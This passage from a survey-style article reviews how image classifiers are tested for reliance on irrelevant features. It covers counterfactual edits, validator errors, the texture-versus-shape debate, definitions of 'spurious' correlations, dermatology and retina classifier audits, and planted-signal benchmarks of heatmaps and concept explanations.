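Simple image processing is more predictable than generative editing. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) avoids generative editors because they can introduce biases of their own. The paper studies tests that compare a VLM's answers to questions such as "Can this person become a salesperson?" for photographs of men and women. The photographs also differ in their objects and backgrounds, so the comparison may measure more than gender. Slightly blurring the background changed the gender gap of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 166% on one dataset, while changing the brightness usually altered the gap by less than 10%. A separate study confirmed that the edits didn't affect how people perceived gender.

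The measured gap evidently depends on more than the person's gender. But blurring the background adds an artefact as well as hiding it, and changing the brightness is a poor placebo for blurring, for the reason Alavi found. The 166% change is relative to the original gap, so it may be small in absolute terms.

### Validators make mistakes too

A validator's error rate can be much lower on ordinary edits than on edits selected because they changed the decision. Alavi tested this with a network trained to find edits that change a classifier's answer while CLIP, acting as the validator, still recognises the original class. On photographs of cats and dogs, the network learned to cover 70% to 99% of the image with a nearly constant striped pattern. The animal was no longer visible, but CLIP could choose only between "cat" and "dog" and gave the original label a probability a little over 50%, which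 was enough to pass. CLIP accepted 79% of the damaged cat and dog images and 92% of the damaged bird images. Any search that keeps only edits that change the decision has this problem to some degree, because it also keeps edits that the validator wrongly accepted.

Rejecting valid edits can hide a dependence. CLIP recognised only 73.6% of the birds in its worst group on Waterbirds with watermarks, so it partly relies on the same irrelevant features as the classifier. It may therefore reject a valid picture of a landbird over water that would have exposed the classifier's dependence. In a simulation, Alavi had the validator reject 90% of the valid edits that changed the prediction. PEEL's formula for the maximum error rate on edited images then gave a result that was too low in 98% of the runs.

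VLMs also react to things unrelated to the edit. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) had five VLMs rate edited images from 1 to 10, then added cues that shouldn't affect the rating. A sticker covering at most 4% of the image changed Qwen3.5's rating of how well the edit followed the instruction by 1.1 points on average, compared with about 0.2 points without any added cue. A false statement that most other evaluators liked the edit raised all five models' ratings.

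The order of the images mattered even more. When Qwen3.5 had to choose the better of two edits, swapping their order reversed 60.9% of its decisions, while repeating the question unchanged reversed 10.5%. This affects any tester who always shows a VLM the original image first. The tester can ask in both orders and keep only the answers that agree, but this leaves some pairs without an answer.

The judges also differed greatly in how consistent their ratings were. In a sham test that added no cue to the image, Gemini 3.5 Flash's rating for following the instruction changed by roughly 1.7 points, compared with about 0.3 for Kimi K2.5. A one-point change in a single rating from some judges therefore means very little.

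Huang and colleagues also needed validators, to check that their cues hadn't damaged the edits. They calibrated the validators on unchanged images, to measure false alarms, and on deliberately damaged images, to measure how much damage the validators missed. People also checked 30 examples of each visual cue. One cue, an enlarged inset of the edited region, still gave mixed results, so the researchers left it out of their totals. A tester can calibrate a pedestrian validator in the same way, by erasing the legs in some photographs and counting how many of those it accepts.

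### False accepts can make retraining fail

Researchers sometimes retrain a classifier on edited images and treat the improvement as support for a finding, as Bender and colleagues did with railway tracks. If retraining doesn't help, the finding may still be correct, because invalid edits teach the classifier wrong labels. Alavi calculated how many false accepts retraining can tolerate in a simple linear model in which every training image is an edited one:

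$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the core feature points to the right label, and $R$ is the total weight of the irrelevant features that the edits have not yet varied. If the share of false accepts reaches $\delta^*$, the classifier fails on its worst group. With $p$ at 0.95, $\delta^*$ is 7.7% when $R$ is 2, 24% when $R$ is 1, and 50% when the edits vary every irrelevant feature. The validator can therefore make more false accepts before the classifier fails if the edits vary more of the irrelevant features.

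Real photographs followed this pattern, although the limits were lower. On Waterbirds with watermarks, edits that varied only the background produced a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%, which fell to 63.4% with 5% false accepts. When the edits varied both the background and the watermark, 10% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 98.2% to 85.9%. The formula had predicted limits of 10% and 50%, respectively. After seeing the results, Alavi adjusted the formula because only about a fifth of the birds were waterbirds. This lowered the predicted limits to 3% and 21%, which fit much better.

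### Features that hide each other

Testing one feature at a time can miss a dependence even when each edit is perfect. In the earlier example with a core feature of weight 3 and two irrelevant features of weight 2, reversing one irrelevant feature leaves the logit at 3, so the decision stays the same. Reversing both lowers the logit to −1 and changes the decision. A tester who reverses each feature separately will therefore miss both dependences unless they record the logit as well as the decision.

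In the UrbanCars training images, cars usually appear against a typical background and next to a typical object, such as a cow for a country car. A normally trained network was 98.5% accurate when both were mostly typical. Accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points when the background was wrong, by 10.1 when the object was wrong, and by 61.4 when both were wrong.

The more features indicate the same class, the harder it is to detect the effect of any one of them from changes in decisions. Alavi added eight small marks, such as a coloured border and a corner patch, to photographs of cats and dogs, so that each mark agreed with the label 95% of the time. Randomising one mark changed at most 1.3% of the decisions, because the combined effect of the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed decisions found none of the marks in three of five training runs, while the test based on logits found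 all eight in every run.

Logits are more sensitive than decisions, but almost every edit moves them a little, and there is no obvious threshold as there is with a changed decision. A logit test is therefore only as reliable as the placebo edit used for comparison. Logits also don't reveal every joint effect. In SAIA's test with two features, either of which was enough on its own, the score didn't move until both had changed, so the tester has to change such features together.

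The number of combinations to test quickly becomes too large. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of blur, contrast and scale, each either absent or at one of five levels of severity. There are 216 combinations, of which 15 involve one change, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three. TestifAI runs only the tests with one or two changes and predicts the results of the rest.

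If the changes act independently, the classifier's accuracy after all of them should be the product of its accuracies after each one. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy after one change and 80% after another should have 72% after both. If it gets only 60% on 1,000 images with both changes, the 12-point gap is strong evidence that the changes interact, because the expected sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points. To allow for interactions, TestifAI trains a separate prediction model on the results of the smaller tests. The model's estimates of average accuracy with three and four changes were off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested network.

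Even when average accuracy is high, one combination of changes can still make the classifier fail. TestifAI's prediction model is trained on the share of correct answers, which can stay at 100% until the last change. Suppose the core feature has a weight of 3 and three irrelevant features each have a weight of 1.2. Reversing the irrelevant features one after another lowers the logit from 6.6 to 4.2, 1.8 and finally −0.6. Every test with one or two changes passes, so those tests give the model no failures to train on. But the logit falls by 2.4 at each step, so a tester who recorded it could have predicted the failure.

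### Do networks prefer texture to shape?

A long dispute about whether classifiers rely on texture shows how much a conclusion can depend on the design of the test. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "clock", while people tended to say "aeroplane". Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

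*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out several flaws in this test. The borrowed texture also included colours and bits of shape, such as parts of the clocks' outlines. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the network more evidence for the texture than for the shape. People answered by clicking on icons of the objects' silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

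Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks saw the same 800 images. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of that on the original images:

| | Shape, 3 × 3 grid | Shape, 6 × 6 grid | Texture | Colour |
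|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. The difference between the two ResNet50s supports the second claim, because both networks have the same architecture.

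The first claim is less certain because the edits differed in strength. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Part of the bigger drop after shuffling is therefore to be expected, even from a network that used both cues equally. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between the pieces, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these edges could affect a network by themselves. A useful control would draw similar edges without moving the pieces. The comparison between people and networks is more convincing, because both saw the same shuffled images and people still recognised most of them.

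The two experiments are also more compatible than their titles suggest. Suppose a network gives texture a weight of 4 and shape a weight of 3. If they point to different objects, the network chooses the one that texture indicates. If the tester removes the texture, shape still gives the right answer with a score of 3, so the network relies more on texture but doesn't need it. Testers can make features conflict to find out what happens when one is misleading, or remove a feature to find out what happens when it is missing.

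### When no edit can isolate the feature

Some features cannot be changed alone. Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a skin lesion's symmetry. Making a symmetric lesion asymmetric requires redrawing much of it, which also changes its area, colour and border length, so a difference check would always fail.

Their method compares unedited images only with others that have the same true label. If the classifier's score still varies with symmetry among images of melanoma, for example, the label can't be the reason, and they conclude that the classifier uses symmetry.

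The researchers first tested the method on simple pictures of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, and the network could detect only one of them, so the researchers knew which one it used. All seven correlated almost perfectly with the network's output. Among pictures with the same label, only the pattern the network used was still significantly related to the output. On real photographs of skin lesions, the method indicated that a classifier used symmetry to recognise seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not to recognise melanoma.

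The method works if the suspected feature varies independently of the others within each class, which it often doesn't in real images. If the more symmetric melanomas also tend to be smaller, a classifier that uses only size will appear to use symmetry. The tester can compare lesions of similar size, but only if someone has thought of size and measured it.

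## Deciding whether an influential feature is irrelevant

A tester who finds that a classifier uses a lesion's symmetry still has to decide whether the classifier should use it. More measurements on the classifier won't help, because the answer depends on facts about skin lesions. Researchers use several criteria to decide what a classifier should ignore, and these sometimes conflict.

### Four criteria

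By the simplest criterion, a feature is irrelevant if the requirement doesn't mention it. Mozumder and colleagues use this criterion in SEFAR, where the feature trees must leave out anything in the precondition. Two testers who read the same requirement will usually agree on whether it mentions a feature such as the colour of the car ahead. But a feature can matter without being mentioned. For example, the rule against accelerating behind a close vehicle applies only if the vehicle is in the same lane. The rule doesn't mention paint on the road, but an edit that moves a lane line could put the vehicle in another lane, where the rule no longer applies.

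Validators usually apply a different criterion, and count a feature as irrelevant if changing it never changes the correct answer. This handles the lane line, and it works well for the snow behind a husky, since the dog would still be a husky on grass. It works badly when the image doesn't determine the correct answer. Whether a mole is a melanoma depends on its cells, so lightening the mole in a photograph doesn't change the correct answer. The mole's colour would therefore count as irrelevant, although dermatologists rely on it.

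Some researchers count a feature as relevant only if it directly causes the label. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) adopts this definition because the link between a cause and its effect should hold when other things change. A model that predicts poor harvests from dry fields in satellite images should keep working in a new region, while one that relies on local barn styles may not. But many useful signs are effects of the label. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) found that wider veins in the retina made a classifier more likely to label a person a smoker. Smoking widens these veins, not the reverse, so a strictly causal definition would call this well-documented sign spurious.

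Hu and colleagues count a change as irrelevant if it doesn't affect a person's judgement. They start with a kind of change that people cope with, such as random noise, and search for the largest amount that the network must tolerate. To avoid testing people at every step, they use a formula that estimates whether a person could see the noise. For one street photograph, the limit was a variance of 0.067, but noise with a variance of only 0.001 misled YOLO v4. People can't react to a change they can't see, so the network shouldn't react to it either. Hu and colleagues point out that each kind of visible change needs its own argument, and nearly all semantic features are visible.

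The human standard also fails on tasks that people can't do. Lang and colleagues studied a classifier that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.94. Doctors aren't trained to do this. If a doctor can only guess, no change to the photograph will affect the doctor's judgement, so every feature the classifier uses will count as irrelevant.

### Trucks, dust storms and blurred objects

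When SEFAR replaced the car ahead with a truck, the driving network sometimes accelerated. This clearly breaks the rule against accelerating, which covers trucks as well as cars. Vehicle type is therefore irrelevant to whether the network may accelerate. But it could be relevant to how hard the network should brake, because a careful driver might leave more room behind a truck, which blocks the view of the road. A test that required identical output for cars and trucks would count this extra caution as an error.

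A feature can also switch between relevant and irrelevant within one scene. With a vehicle 7 meters ahead, the colour of the traffic light doesn't matter, because the car must not accelerate either way. Once that vehicle drives away, another requirement applies, and a green light means the car must accelerate. A tester should therefore check an edit against all the system's requirements. For example, if an edit turns the vehicle ahead into a stopped school bus, the rule against accelerating still applies, but the rule against passing now applies too.

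It is harder to decide whether dust storms on Mars are irrelevant. The requirement is that the network must detect big rocks if the terrain contains them. A storm doesn't remove a rock from the terrain, so the precondition still holds even if dust hides the rock so completely that no network could find it. Under the human-perception criterion, the network wouldn't have to detect that rock, but the rover could still hit it. It would be better to split the requirement in two, so that the network must detect any visible rock and the rover must stop when visibility is poor. Someone would also have to check how many of SEFAR's failing dust-storm images still show the rock.

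Backgrounds raise a different problem because they can be good evidence. Suppose a blurred shape is equally likely to be a boat or a car, and that 90% of boats but 5% of cars appear on water. If the shape is on water, the probability that it's a boat is $0.90/(0.90+0.05)$, or about 95%. A classifier that ignored the water would have to guess. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a trade-off for a mathematical model of regression. The trade-off implies that using a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data.

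Trained networks do use this kind of evidence. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise either to the object or to the background in photographs from ten classes. On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object. For ships and birds, however, noise in the background often did more harm, although every network was over 90% accurate on the original photographs. Moayeri and colleagues call the idea that spurious features are always harmful "incomplete", and cite earlier work in which removing such features lowered accuracy and affected some groups more than others. (They also found that training a ResNet to resist tiny deliberate changes made it relatively more sensitive to backgrounds. Singla and Feizi's features came from such a network, so background features may be overrepresented in their results.)

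A requirement constrains the network's answers, so the network may use any evidence that produces the right ones. If a classifier must answer "ship" whenever there is a ship, it may use the sea as a clue, as long as it also recognises a ship in dry dock. Relying on the sea violates the requirement only when it leads to a wrong answer.

### Why the training data can't settle the question

It might seem that a large enough training set would reveal which features a classifier should use. Lin and colleagues show with a small example that it can't. Suppose the training images are handwritten digits, each with the shape of a 0 or a 1 and coloured red or green. Red goes with the label 0 and green with the label 1, but neither shape nor colour always matches the label:

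| What matches the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Only colour | 21.25% |
| Only shape | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

One explanation is that shape determines the label, with errors in 25% of cases. Two sources of images then add a colour based on the label, which matches it in 80% of images from one source and 90% from the other. If each source provides half the images, colour matches the label in 85% of them, and shape and colour both match it in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$.

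The other explanation is that colour determines the label with a 15% error rate, and the sources add a shape that matches the label 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the source. Shape then matches the label 75% of the time overall, and both features match it in $0.85 \times 0.75 = 63.75\%$ of images. This share is the same under both explanations, as are the shares of images where only colour matches, only shape matches, or neither does.

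An algorithm given only the images and labels can't tell these explanations apart, however many images it gets. Yet the explanations imply that different features will stay reliable at a new source. Lin and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever a spurious feature is associated with the label, because a different causal process could have produced the same data with a different set of stable features.

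The explanations do differ if someone has recorded which source each image came from:

| Share of images in which the feature matches the label | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| If shape determines the label: shape | 75% | 75% |
| If shape determines the label: colour | 80% | 90% |
| If colour determines the label: shape | 80% | 70% |
| If colour determines the label: colour | 85% | 85% |

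The feature that determines the label is the one whose match rate stays the same. Lin and colleagues built a dataset for each explanation and trained classifiers on both. They then tested the classifiers on images from a new source, where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Training method | Knows the sources? | Accuracy if shape is stable | Accuracy if colour is stable |
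|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which gives more weight to images that a simple network gets wrong | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which infers the sources from a first network's behaviour | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which looks for features that work equally well at every source | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that the first network relies mainly on the spurious feature. That assumption is wrong in Lin and colleagues' second dataset, so if they had tested EIIL only on the first dataset, it would have seemed to solve the problem. Some discovery methods make similar assumptions. FACTS, for example, treats a biased network's errors as a guide to spurious features. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but the feature that the biased network prefers may be the relevant one.

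The extra information can also be the time or place at which someone collected each image, rather than a list of sources. Lin and colleagues' method infers groups from this information, which works only if the unstable feature varies between those times or places. A stable feature can also be irrelevant. If every hospital put the same tag on X-rays of its sickest patients, the tag would predict illness equally well everywhere, but a radiologist would still want the classifier to ignore it.

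Alavi uses edits to supply part of the missing information. Recolouring a digit from red to green shows whether the classifier's answer changes, but a validator has to decide whether it should have changed. In some experiments in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees an original image next to an edited one and decides whether to use the edited image for retraining or discard it. As a control, a "random teacher" makes the same choice by chance. If both teachers improved the classifier equally, the benefit would come from having more images rather than from the person's judgement.

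### Dermatologists examine five skin-cancer classifiers

Detect uses a VLM's majority vote to judge whether a feature is relevant. Models can make odd mistakes at this. Alavi used a language model to separate an object's properties from its context, and the model classed blond hair as context for a classifier whose task was to recognise blond hair. Medical researchers have instead asked specialists to judge relevance.

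*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, examines five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless growths that resemble them. Two came from academic research, two came from smartphone apps, and the researchers modelled the fifth on the winner of a 2020 competition. For each classifier, they trained image generators to make two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier classifies as benign and one as malignant.

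Two dermatologists independently reviewed thousands of these images in random order, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then described every difference they noticed. They could use their own words, so the study could find features that nobody had listed.

The differences fell into three broad groups:

| The researchers' assessment | Features |
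|---|---|
| Dermatologists use it too | Darker pigment in the lesion, a greater number of colours, irregular pigment networks |
| Debatable | Brown spots on the surrounding skin, hair, skin grooves |
| Almost certainly undesirable | Lighting, the image's colour balance |

The debatable features may carry real information. Brown spots can reflect past sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. Hair and skin grooves may indicate where on the body the lesion is. Whether a classifier should use such clues depends on its purpose. They might help estimate a patient's overall risk, but they would be a poor reason to call a particular mole malignant.

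The judgement that colour balance is irrelevant has the best support, because the researchers could test its effect directly by shifting the colours of all 20,260 images in one collection. A pinker tint made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to predict "benign" and another, Scanoma, more likely to predict "malignant", as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. A genuine sign of melanoma would be unlikely to have opposite effects on two classifiers. Darker surrounding skin consistently pushed the classifiers towards "malignant" in ordinary photographs, but the generators may have changed skin tone and lighting together, so the researchers can't tell which was responsible.

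A classifier can also use a relevant feature wrongly. In images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, darker pigment in a lesion made ModelDerm more likely to classify the lesion as benign. ModelDerm's training data included no such images. A tester who sorted features only into relevant and irrelevant would have marked pigment as relevant and missed this error.

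The study also gives a reason not to rely entirely on agreement with experts. Scanoma matched the dermatologists' judgements most closely, yet other classifiers were more accurate. And the dermatologists could report only what they could see and describe, so they may have missed patterns that only a network would detect.

### Eyeliner, X-ray exposure and pale eyelids

Lang and colleagues used StylEx, the generator that learns to reproduce one classifier's decisions, on eight tasks involving photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Doctors already perform some of these tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but not others, such as estimating blood sugar from a photograph of the eye. A panel of medical specialists, social scientists and machine-learning engineers examined images of the most influential features and discussed what each feature was and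 why it might affect the classifier's answer.

| Feature | Classifier's output | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens | Cataract more likely | Known sign |
| Enlarged left side of the heart | Abnormal X-ray more likely | Known sign |
| Exposure of the X-ray | Abnormal X-ray more or less likely | Probably an artefact, because sicker patients more often have X-rays in bed, where exposure varies more |
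| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin more likely | Probably a confounder, because both are linked to sex and age |
| Paler eyelid margin | High blood sugar more likely | New hypothesis, possibly gland disease related to diabetes |

Known signs served as a check on StylEx. If it had not found the spokes in a cataract classifier, its other results would have been hard to trust. The eyeliner finding had some independent support, since thicker eyeliner also raised the classifier's score for "female". The exposure result needs more care because the paper describes the effect as over-exposure in one place and under-exposure in another.

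None of the four criteria can separate the eyeliner from the pale eyelid. A requirement to detect high blood sugar wouldn't mention eyelids. Making the eyelid paler in a photograph doesn't change the patient's blood, a pale eyelid doesn't cause diabetes, and doctors don't diagnose diabetes this way. The same is true of eyeliner and low haemoglobin. But disease might produce the pale eyelid, whereas the link with eyeliner reflects who tends to wear it. The panel needed medical and social knowledge to see this, and even then it could only hypothesize about the eyelid.

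That hypothesis is also weaker than it may look. Lang and colleagues intended to study classifiers with an AUC above roughly 0.8, but the blood-sugar classifier reached only 0.70. Panels can also explain surprising results after the fact. A pale ring around the cornea made this classifier less likely to report high blood sugar, although both the ring and high blood sugar tend to become more common with age. The panel suggested that the sickest older patients had left the screening programme that supplied the photographs. This is plausible, but if the effect had gone the other way, age would have explained it just as well. The panel's explanation would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the result in a different group of patients. Lang and colleagues stress that their method was not designed to establish causes, and they report that the experts couldn't make sense of some features.

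More recent work has concentrated on making better images for such audits. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) turns healthy images into diseased ones using only the classifier, but leaves to future work whether clinicians find the results useful. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid. The researchers trained them on data in which the X-ray's view and the diagnosis agreed in 50% to 95% of cases, then generated the same test X-rays in the other view. As the correlation increased, the AUC on the generated images fell towards chance, while the AUC on the originals declined more slowly. This is good evidence that the classifiers depended on the view, but the researchers had chosen the view as the irrelevant feature in advance, so they did not have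 to decide whether an unexpected feature was irrelevant.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by coincidence or because a third factor influences both variables. Researchers in machine learning seldom use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers and recorded why each one considered a correlation spurious. Many papers gave more than one reason:

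| Objection to the correlation | Papers |
|---|---|
| It doesn't hold in new data | 126 (44%) |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Using it could cause harm | 80 (28%) |
| A person wouldn't use it | 53 (18%) |
| It isn't causal | 12 (4%) |

These objections can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night sky, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model could use it to predict the tides quite well, and it will hold as long as there is a moon.

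Bell and Wang also criticise each objection separately. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, and researchers rarely specify which new data they have in mind. Human vision is an uncertain standard because some findings about perception differ between societies. Relevance often depends on the available labels. For example, ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and one photograph in that class shows a person holding one. The person counts as irrelevant because ImageNet has no label for anglers. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer wants and is rarely a property of the data.

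Formal definitions can leave this choice unstated. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. But an attribute that correlates with the label does predict it in the training data, so the definition makes sense only if someone has already decided in which other situations the attribute should fail to predict the label.

A written requirement addresses much of this criticism, because the developer has to state the intention before the test. Two people who disagree about whether water is relevant to recognising birds can still agree that if the requirement is to label every landbird "landbird", a landbird over water must get that label. The set of images the requirement applies to also makes clear which new data matter. The tester then only has to show that changing a feature made the network break this requirement while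 the precondition still held, not that the feature is spurious in general.

Some of the disagreement is then about how the requirement is worded. Hu and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as a pedestrian, so two testers could disagree on whether a rule about pedestrians covers someone pushing a bicycle. A requirement can also be too weak to rule out behavior that people object to as harmful. Suppose a car must stop before it reaches a pedestrian, and it stops 5 meters away from people with light skin but 1 meter away from people with dark skin. The car meets the requirement every time, so to count the difference as a failure, the developers would have to add a second requirement, such as a minimum distance for everyone.

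## How often hidden features are found in controlled tests

The panel of specialists who studied the blood-sugar classifier couldn't count the features they missed, because nobody had a complete list. To measure how often a method finds a hidden feature, researchers need to know in advance what the feature is, so they usually plant one themselves.

They first add the feature to the training images of one class, such as a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They then train a network and check that its decisions really depend on the tag. Finally, they hand the network to a person or program that doesn't know about the tag, and record whether the tag comes to light. (For SAIA's benchmark, the researchers wrote the dependence into each detector's scoring rule, so no training was needed.)

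### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues published an influential test of this kind in 2022. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, grade knee X-rays for arthritis, or recognise ten breeds of dog. For each task, they planted a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background in the images of a single class.

They confirmed the dependence with the spurious score, which is the share of images that switch class when the signal is added. They compared networks that scored above 0.85 with normal networks, which scored below 0.1. This separates the two groups clearly, but it leaves out networks in which the signal changes, say, 40% of decisions.

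The researchers tested heatmaps, concept scores and training-example rankings as explanations. Concept scores measure how strongly a class's logit responds to a chosen concept vector, and the rankings list the training images that most influenced the network's output for a given test image.

The heatmap tests measured three things. The first was whether a dependent network's heatmap highlights the tag when the tag is in the image, which matters to a tester who already suspects it. The second was how closely the heatmaps of dependent and normal networks resemble each other on images without the tag, the only images an unsuspecting tester might look at. The third was whether a normal network's heatmap also highlights the tag, which would be a false alarm. Resemblance was scored with a standard measure that gives almost 0 for two random images and 1 for identical images. In this study, 0.2 to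 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

The table shows how well heatmaps matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The gradient method marks the pixels to which the score is most sensitive, and Guided Backpropagation is a variant that keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network:

| Images | Heatmap method | Network that depends on the tag | Normal network |
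|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it. For dogs, the gradient heatmap matched the tag slightly better in the normal network than in the dependent one. A tester who saw a bright tag on such a heatmap would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. The heatmaps barely highlighted the blurred background. Even for dependent networks tested on blurred images, the match was never above 0.35.

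For images without the tag, the scores alone don't show whether a tester would notice anything. On hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a tester. By their own scale, though, these scores mean a weak resemblance, so the heatmaps of the two kinds of network did differ. But any two networks might differ this much, and a tester with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

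Concept scores raised no false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but they did not reveal the blur. When the researchers scored only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between dependent and normal networks. The training-example rankings also worked only if the tester started from an image containing the signal. With a tagged X-ray, more of the top-ranked training images had tags, but the tester would already need some suspicion of the tag to choose a tagged X-ray.

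Some methods generate candidate concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. In one trial, segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred people judge the networks

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median answers:

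| What participants saw | Not told, normal network | Not told, dependent network | Told, normal network | Told, dependent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the dependent networks. Heatmaps and concept scores made them a little warier, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Training examples produced the same median rating for both kinds of network. Only participants who knew about possible signals and saw concept scores gave the dependent networks a median rating below 3.

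Participants rated whether they would recommend the network, so the ratings don't show how many of them could have named the signal. The study also tested only people looking at individual explanations, not SpRAy's clusters of heatmaps, searches of image generators, or AI agents.

### A reply about what the explanations contain

In a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) used a trained detector instead of a person to judge the explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that depended on it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 networks. The explanation method's score is the detector's accuracy, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

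The idea comes from information theory. If the detector were as good as possible, its average error $\ell$, measured in bits, would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(E_{\text{dep}}, E_{\text{norm}})$$

where $E_{\text{dep}}$ and $E_{\text{norm}}$ are the distributions of explanations from dependent and normal networks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, $D_{JS}$, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The real detectors were seldom good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

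They used two collections of computer-drawn shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional:

| Explanation | Planted signal | Accuracy, flat shapes | Accuracy, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Small square | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| | Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| | Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Training examples | Small square | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| | Stripe | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| | Noise over the whole image | 0.80 | 0.70 |
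| Concepts | Small square | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| | Stripe | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | Noise over the whole image | 0.74 | 0.57 |

All of these results are better than guessing. On the 3D shapes, the dependence could be detected from heatmaps almost every time, even for images that had no planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have warned a person.

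The reply therefore disputes the claim that these explanations are ineffective, if that means that they contain no usable information about the dependence. But it supports the finding that people fail to notice the dependence. The signal was "unknown" only in a limited sense, because the detector had learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which depended on that signal. A tester who has one network and doesn't suspect any particular signal has no such training set. Training the detector on networks that depend on the square and testing it on networks that depend on the stripe would be more relevant.

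The perfect scores on unrelated images are also slightly suspicious. Cardozo and colleagues built an artificial "ideal" heatmap, which highlights the signal exactly when the network would use it. With this heatmap, the detector could only guess on unrelated images, so the real heatmaps must have differed in some other way. Perhaps training on images with the signal changes a network's heatmaps in general, and the detector learned to recognise that change.

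### SpRAy and five repair methods in 2026

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a more demanding test. They trained networks on five kinds of images and made two versions of the training data for four of them. In the symmetric version, the irrelevant feature matched the class in all but 20 of the 1,000 images (98%), and 4 of those 20 were in the validation set.

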